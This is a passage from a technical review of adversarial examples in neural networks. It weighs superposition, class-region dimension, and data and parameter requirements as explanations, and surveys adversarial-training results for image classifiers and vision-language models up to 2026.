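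Suppose a layer stores 100 features as directions in 20 dimensions, spread as evenly as possible. The dot product of two different directions is then typically about 0.2 or −0.2. An attacker can raise the reading for feature 1 by changing the strength of each of the other 99 features by 0.05, up if its dot product with feature 1 is positive and down if it is negative. Each change adds only $0.05\times0.2=0.01$ to the reading, but together they add 0.99, about as much as if feature 1 were fully present. The whole change has an ℓ2 size of $0.05\times\sqrt{99}\approx0.5$. A change of the same size to feature 1 alone would raise the reading by only 0.5. If the signs of the 99 changes were random, the reading would typically change by about 0.1.

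Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument has the same form, but its small terms come from pixels instead of features. Here, the changed features can be unrelated to the target class, as long as their directions in the network's representation overlap with the target's.

### Testing superposition in small networks

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis tested this with networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition through the data, because a network stores more features in the same space when more of them are absent from a typical input. They trained 30 networks on data of varying density and attacked them with perturbations limited to a tenth of the average input's size, measured in ℓ2 norm.

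Vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per dimension, except for one clear dip where the networks arranged their features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Each feature in such a pair interferes only with the other, so an attacker has no small contributions to add up. This explanation fits the formula above, but Gorton and Lewis list the dip among the findings that need more work. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and features in a standard network interfered with each other about twice as much, on average, as those in an adversarially trained one. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter too.

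Nobody can count the features in a real network directly, so the evidence from ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet is indirect. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of active features. The autoencoders rebuilt the layers of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. PGD examples also activated more of the autoencoder's features than clean images did. In the last stage of the network, the averages were 351 features for PGD examples, 126 for clean images and 128 for one-step FGSM examples.

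Gorton and Lewis could think of no other change that would make the layers easier to rebuild, but another possibility is that a robust network's outputs vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to compress however the network packs its features. The ResNet-18 results also show only what happens to a proxy for superposition when a network becomes more robust, not whether reducing superposition makes a network more robust. Gorton and Lewis had no way to reduce superposition in a real network, and acknowledge that they therefore can't tell how much of the vulnerability comes from superposition.

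Stevinson and colleagues came closest to this test. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other datasets, and inserted a narrow layer just before the last step. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, this layer was between 20 and 100 units wide. The narrow layer makes the directions for different classes overlap by a controlled amount, and attacks on these networks had the structure expected from the overlaps. But the method controls only the class directions at the end of the network, not the features in earlier layers. Narrowing a layer also restricts how much information passes through it, so any loss of robustness could have a cause other than the overlap.

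Their toy networks gave clearer results. They calculated the best possible attack from the overlaps and compared it with the perturbation that PGD found. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions, was between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with 0 for random perturbations. Transfer of attacks between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that a network can be vulnerable without it.

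### What does superposition predict?

Researchers debating the hypothesis online have disagreed about how to test it. One critic argued that a narrow layer must pack information more densely, so deep, narrow networks should be less robust than shallow, wide ones, but Huang and colleagues had found the opposite in 2022. Another researcher replied that two networks with the same features and number of neurons should have about the same amount of superposition, whatever their shape. Neither side can settle this without a way to measure superposition in both networks.

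The critic also pointed out that the toy experiments might confuse two causes. A network that learns more features has more superposition, but it also gives an attacker more features to exploit.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026) suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network give up its non-robust features, which leaves it fewer features to store. Elimadi used the same kind of toy network, with 30 strong features standing in for robust features and 70 weak ones for non-robust features. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity. The standard networks kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

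However, the network was unlikely to keep the weak features. Their values never exceeded 0.2, while the attack budget was roughly 1, so an attack could easily erase or invent them. The network also had to reconstruct its input rather than classify it. The strong features are 30 times larger than the weak ones, so leaving out a weak feature adds only about 1/900 as much squared error as leaving out a strong one. In a classifier, a faint feature can be as useful as an obvious one, and dropping it may reduce accuracy much more. The experiment still shows that superposition can fall as a side effect of which features a network keeps.

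Superposition, then, mostly describes how a network stores features, both robust and non-robust. It becomes a rival explanation when an attack works through unrelated features that share space with the target. Gorton and Lewis think it can also explain the retraining result, because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. But it would also have to explain why the second network does well on unaltered photographs. If an attack produced "cat" by adding faint traces of wheels and sky, learning to associate those traces with cats would not help much with pictures of real cats. It could help if the overlapping features also occur together in the data, and Stevinson and colleagues report that correlations in the data shape the overlaps. Repeating the retraining experiment on toy data with known features would test this.

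### How much of image space is a cat?

Salvatore and colleagues looked at the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set (the class region), they start with an image of random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence passes 90%. They measure how widely the samples spread with the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

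where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along their $j$-th main direction. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the natural images of a class. The gap was even larger for an ImageNet network, with over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions compared with about 20. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region that extends in almost every direction must come close to every image, including those of other classes.

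They illustrate this with a region shaped like an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) of $d$ dimensions, placed at random in a space of $D$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac d6}-R\Big\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. In each of these, the squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6. The second term is the remaining gap within the ellipsoid's own directions. In their example, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions to about 50 for one that has them all.

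But the size of the region matters as much as its dimension. A ball that spans all 3,072 dimensions but has a radius of only 1 is at a squared distance of about 468, nearly as far away as a ten-dimensional region.

Salvatore and colleagues then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to above 70%. In the more robust networks, the class regions had lower participation ratios and were farther from random noise, though the ratio for the most robust networks was still about 250. In one of these, samples from the regions with the lowest ratios, between 80 and 140, looked like horses, dogs and deer, whereas samples from less robust networks looked like noise. However, the most robust networks had all received some form of adversarial training, and none had been trained to have smaller regions, so adversarial training could have caused both the robustness and the smaller regions.

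For CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, the set of images scoring above 0.6 for the prompt "a photo of a bedroom" had a participation ratio of more than 135,000. A string of random letters gave almost the same figure, so the dimension of these regions evidently has little to do with the complexity of the concept. The 0.6 cut-off also excludes ordinary photographs, which typically score about 0.3 for a simple description of what they show.

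### What the dimension measures

In the strict sense, every class region has the full 3,072 dimensions. If a continuous classifier gives an image a 95% probability of being a cat, it must give more than 90% to every image within some small distance of that one, and these images fill a ball that extends in all directions. The same is true of a perfectly robust classifier, and of people, who still see a cat when a faint speckle is added to the image.

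The participation ratio can still distinguish between regions because it measures how evenly the samples spread, but it also depends on where the samples come from. A standard network becomes confident after a very small change to the noise, so the samples are still almost pure noise. With the million samples that Salvatore and colleagues used, unchanged noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. Their figure of 3,060 therefore reflects the very short distance from random noise to every class region of a standard network more than it reflects the dimension of those regions.

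In a robust network, the gradient has to change the noise much more before the network is confident. These changes come from the same network and push toward the same class, so they give the samples a common structure and lower the ratio. This may account for part of the correlation between distance and dimension across the 18 networks.

The comparison with natural images has a different problem, which is that the figure of 10 describes the photographs in CIFAR-10, not all the images people would recognise as cats. Those also include drawings, photographs with strange colours, and faint cats behind television static. A large collection of cats behind heavy static would have a much higher participation ratio than the photographs, because most of its variation would come from the static. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to sample people's class regions the way they sample a network's,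 starting from noise. People would surely not call pure noise a cat, so a large gap would probably remain, but nobody knows how large.

Salvatore and colleagues present their account as an alternative to non-robust features, but the two are compatible. They argue that if such features were the only cause, robust networks would merely ignore some of them, whereas the whole region these networks assign to each class shrinks. But if a network adds up thousands of faint features, changing each of them slightly can make it classify almost any image as "cat", so its region for cats is very large. If adversarial training removes those features, the region should shrink. The size of a region explains why a photograph of a dog has some "cat" image close by, but not the retraining result, which requires the change from the dog to the "cat" to contain something that real cats have.

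## Do more data, larger networks or adversarial training remove the problem?

If overfitting or poor optimisation causes adversarial examples, they should become rarer as networks become more accurate, even without training for robustness. If they come from non-robust features instead, they should persist, because those features help more accurate networks too. Only training that penalises the use of non-robust features should then help, and it will lower standard accuracy unless the network can learn enough robust features to replace them.

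Learning to be robust may also take more data and larger networks than learning to be accurate. If so, a robust classifier for photographs could exist, but the usual training sets and networks could be too small to produce one. Theorists have proved versions of this for both the amount of data and the number of parameters.

### The price in data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed two classes that are round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions:

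$$x\sim\mathcal N(y\,\theta,\ \sigma^2 I),\qquad \|\theta\|_2=\sqrt d,$$

where $y$ is +1 or −1 and the noise $\sigma$ can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. A simple learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results into a weight vector $w$, and classifies a new input by the sign of $w\cdot x$. A single training example is enough for this learner to get at least 99% of unaltered inputs right.

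With $n$ examples, $w$ is $\theta$ plus leftover noise of about $\sigma/\sqrt n$ in each coordinate. On an unaltered input, $\theta$ contributes about $d$ to the score, and the noise mostly cancels. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $\varepsilon$ moves every coordinate against the sign of its weight, so the noisy weights all add to the damage, which comes to roughly $\varepsilon\sigma d/\sqrt n$. The learner can withstand this only if the damage is smaller than $d$, which requires

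$$n\gtrsim\varepsilon^2\sigma^2\approx\varepsilon^2\sqrt d.$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method can do much better. With fewer than $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, up to a constant factor, any method's expected robust accuracy is at most about 50%, which a classifier can get by always giving the same answer.

When $d=3{,}072$, $\sigma=5$, $\varepsilon=0.25$ and every coordinate of $\theta$ is 1 or −1, the learner classifies about 98% of unaltered inputs correctly after one example, but only about half of the attacked ones. After ten examples, both figures are above 99.9%. More data therefore removes the vulnerability in this problem, though it could not in the toy trade-off theorem of Tsipras and colleagues.

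How many extra examples robustness requires also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second problem in which every value is either −1 or +1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to −1 or +1 does not. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, which may be why researchers reached about 90% robust accuracy on them early on. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted its attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. Such a gap would be expected if 50,000 training images were too few.

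The extra images don't need labels, according to Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*. They split the robust error into a part that measures accuracy and a part that measures whether predictions change under perturbation, and only the first depends on labels. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that more data can widen the gap in accuracy between a robust model and a standard one.

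### The price in parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how large a model must be to fit its training data smoothly. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most the output can change per unit of ℓ2 change in the input. If the constant is $L$ and the output for an image is +1, an attacker has to move the image by at least $1/L$ to lower the output to 0.

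Suppose that a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisily labelled examples in $d$ dimensions more closely than the noise should allow, so that it has memorised some of the noise. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant must then satisfy

$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

About $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ examples, but the model's Lipschitz constant is then at least of order $\sqrt d$, or about 55 for CIFAR-10 images. Keeping it near 1 takes about $nd$ parameters.

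The proof, like the sphere results, uses concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it is unlikely to match labels that vary at random. For a given function with Lipschitz constant $L$, the probability of fitting all $n$ examples is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent only about $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so probably none of them fits unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

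Bubeck and Sellke also made rough estimates, which they call highly speculative, of how many parameters a network needs to be robust on real images. They replaced the number of pixels with a much smaller effective dimension, because images don't vary freely in every direction. For MNIST this gives one to ten million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. For ImageNet, the estimate is 10 to 100 billion, at least ten times the size of the networks that researchers had trained robustly by then.

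The theorem concerns ℓ2 changes and the steepest point of the function, while these experiments measured accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. The theorem also assumes that the parameters aren't extremely large. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses the case without that assumption.

A model that is too small has to change its output sharply to memorise noisy labels, much like the network Nakkiran trained on mislabelled black and white squares. This fragility is closer to a bug than to a feature of the data, and Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training before the model fits the noise could avoid it. Their bound also gives only the minimum number of parameters needed, so a network can meet it and still be fragile.

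### Standard training at larger scale

Higher standard accuracy has not made standard networks robust. The WideResNet that Salvatore and colleagues tested in 2026 classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but 0% under attack with perturbations of up to 8/255. A standard ResNet-50 already did this poorly under attack in 2019, with a much smaller perturbation limit.

More data and larger networks do help with changes that people can see. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They covered objects with coloured geometric patterns, added noise and blur, and used drawings in place of photographs. Ten times as much training data lowered the rate at which these changes caused errors by 3.2 percentage points on average, and ten times as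 many parameters lowered it by 13.4 points. The models with more data also tended to be larger, so the two figures partly measure the same effect. At 3.2 points per factor of ten, going from the smallest dataset to the largest would lower the rate by less than 14 points.

None of these changes was computed from the gradient of the model under test or limited by a perturbation budget, so the results provide little evidence about non-robust features.

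### The leaderboard in 2026

Adversarial training has made much more progress. Besides AutoAttack scores, the RobustBench leaderboard accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model, in case AutoAttack makes it look too robust. Bunzel compared its leaders in July 2026 with the best standard models on the same datasets:

| Benchmark | Best standard model, standard accuracy | Most robust model, standard accuracy | Most robust model, robust accuracy |
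|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.50% | 93.60% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 99.50% | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 96.08% | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 91.00% | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four robust models date from 2024, as do the newest entries on the leaderboard, so better models may exist elsewhere. The four models all use MeanSparse, which changes a trained network so that feature values close to their average are replaced by that average.

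The gap between standard and robust accuracy has narrowed. It was 41.5 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues in 2017 and is 18.3 points for the leader in the table, even though the leader was tested with AutoAttack, which is harder than the 20-step PGD used in 2017.

Robust networks have also become more accurate on unaltered images. In 2019, the average standard accuracy of new ImageNet entries was 25 points below that of the best standard model. By 2024, the gap was under 14 points. Part of this gap is unrelated to robustness, because the best standard models often have larger designs and more training data. When Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with a standard model of the same architecture, the average difference was 8.5 points. The loss of accuracy varies widely between datasets, as it did for the medical images.

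### How far can adversarial training scale?

Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from larger networks and from millions of synthetic images made by image generators. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much further this approach could go. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss with

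$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ stays. A fuller version of the formula lets $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

The fit helped them choose a better balance between network size and data. Their best network reached 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, the latter about three percentage points above the previous record. MeanSparse later raised the robust accuracy of a network of the same design to 75.28%.

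The same fit predicts that robust accuracy at 8/255 will level off near 90%, no matter how large the network is or how good the data are. Reaching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. This is billions of times more computation than any of the training runs used for the fit, so the estimate is very uncertain. It also assumes that the training method stays the same.

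To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, the team looked at the 2,629 test images that its best network got wrong under attack. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to classify them. The team counted an image as still fitting its original label if at least two of the four gave that label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer fitted their labels. Some had become too ambiguous to recognise, and in 39% of the 727, at least two of the three people saw the same wrong class as the network.

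If people got all the other test images right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. The match is suggestive but could be a coincidence, since the formula contains no human data and the check used only three people, all from the research team. The invalid images are less surprising, because Gaziv and colleagues had already found that attacks on robust networks can change what people see, although with much larger perturbations.

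So a budget of 8/255 does not always preserve the class of a CIFAR-10 image, and a network with perfect robust accuracy would sometimes give an answer that people reject. But this explains only part of the shortfall. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and it still fails on 1,902 images that remain recognisable.

Adversarial training may need less computation relative to original training as models grow, at least for text. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), small language models learned to detect spam, with a target of keeping a strong attack's success rate below 10%. The smallest model needed adversarial training that used about 0.3% as much computation as its original training, and the largest needed about 0.03%. No model reached the target when trained against a weaker attack, whatever its size.

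### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about images, usually by passing the output of an image encoder such as CLIP to a language model. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, tested several on 200 photographs that other researchers had altered by up to 16/255 in attacks on different models. Each model picked a label from a list, with and without first writing out its reasoning:

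| Model | Adversarial training | Labels to choose from | Original images | Altered images | Altered images, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 1,000 | 63.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 1,000 | 57.0% | 13.0% | 18.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 30 | 69.5% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-1.5 | Brief, encoder only | 30 | 61.5% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 | Extensive | 30 | 62.0% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

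The two largest models had a harder task, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of the small LLaVA models. But their accuracy fell by more than half on the altered images, and reasoning recovered little of the loss. McDonald and colleagues also cite an earlier test of OpenAI's o1 on these images, in which far more reasoning lowered the attack's success rate only from 46% to 39%. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than these and may behave differently.

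In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) built Delta2-LLaVA using adversarial training from the start on images and captions collected from the web. Its score stayed at 62.0% on the altered images, but this makes it look more robust than it is, because nobody had designed those images to fool it.

Direct attacks give a better measure. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, built versions of LLaVA with different image encoders and attacked each one at 8/255, averaging the results over four sets of questions:

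| Image encoder and training | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 54.6% | 0% |
| Standard CLIP, then adversarial training of LLaVA | 36.5% | 0% |
| Encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet only | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| Encoder adversarially trained on web images and captions | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same encoder, then adversarial training of LLaVA | 49.4% | 30.2% |

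The web-trained encoder is the same size as standard CLIP, and using it lowered accuracy on original images by less than three points. The encoder trained only on ImageNet did much worse on both measures, which fits the idea that robustness needs more data, although this encoder was also smaller. The second row suggests that the weakness lies in the encoder. Adversarial training there changed the language model and the layer connecting it to CLIP, but not CLIP itself, and these later parts could not make up for CLIP's fragile features.

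Robustness to small perturbations doesn't always extend to other misleading images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia and MaungMaung, 2026) found that adversarially trained versions of CLIP can be more vulnerable than the original to misleading images that contain no computed perturbation.

### What the narrower gap means for each account

Standard networks became far more accurate between 2013 and 2026 but stayed almost completely vulnerable to perturbations of the usual sizes. This counts against the view that adversarial examples will disappear as models improve. A weaker version of that view is still plausible, because too little data or too few parameters can also make a network fragile. The gains in robustness from synthetic images and larger networks support it, but researchers obtained those gains by combining scale with adversarial training.

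The account of non-robust features predicts this pattern, but the pattern is not strong evidence for that account over the others. If gradient descent tends to find fragile solutions, or if features interfere inside the network, standard training should also leave networks vulnerable, and including the attack in the loss should also help. The smaller class regions of robust networks don't show which account is right either.

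More data and larger networks could not have narrowed the gap so much if the early loss of standard accuracy had come entirely from an unavoidable conflict between accurate and robust features. Some conflict may remain in the last few points, because a network that ignores a useful pattern has to find the same information elsewhere. Comparing standard and robust networks of the same design as both receive more data would show whether the remaining gap keeps shrinking or levels off.
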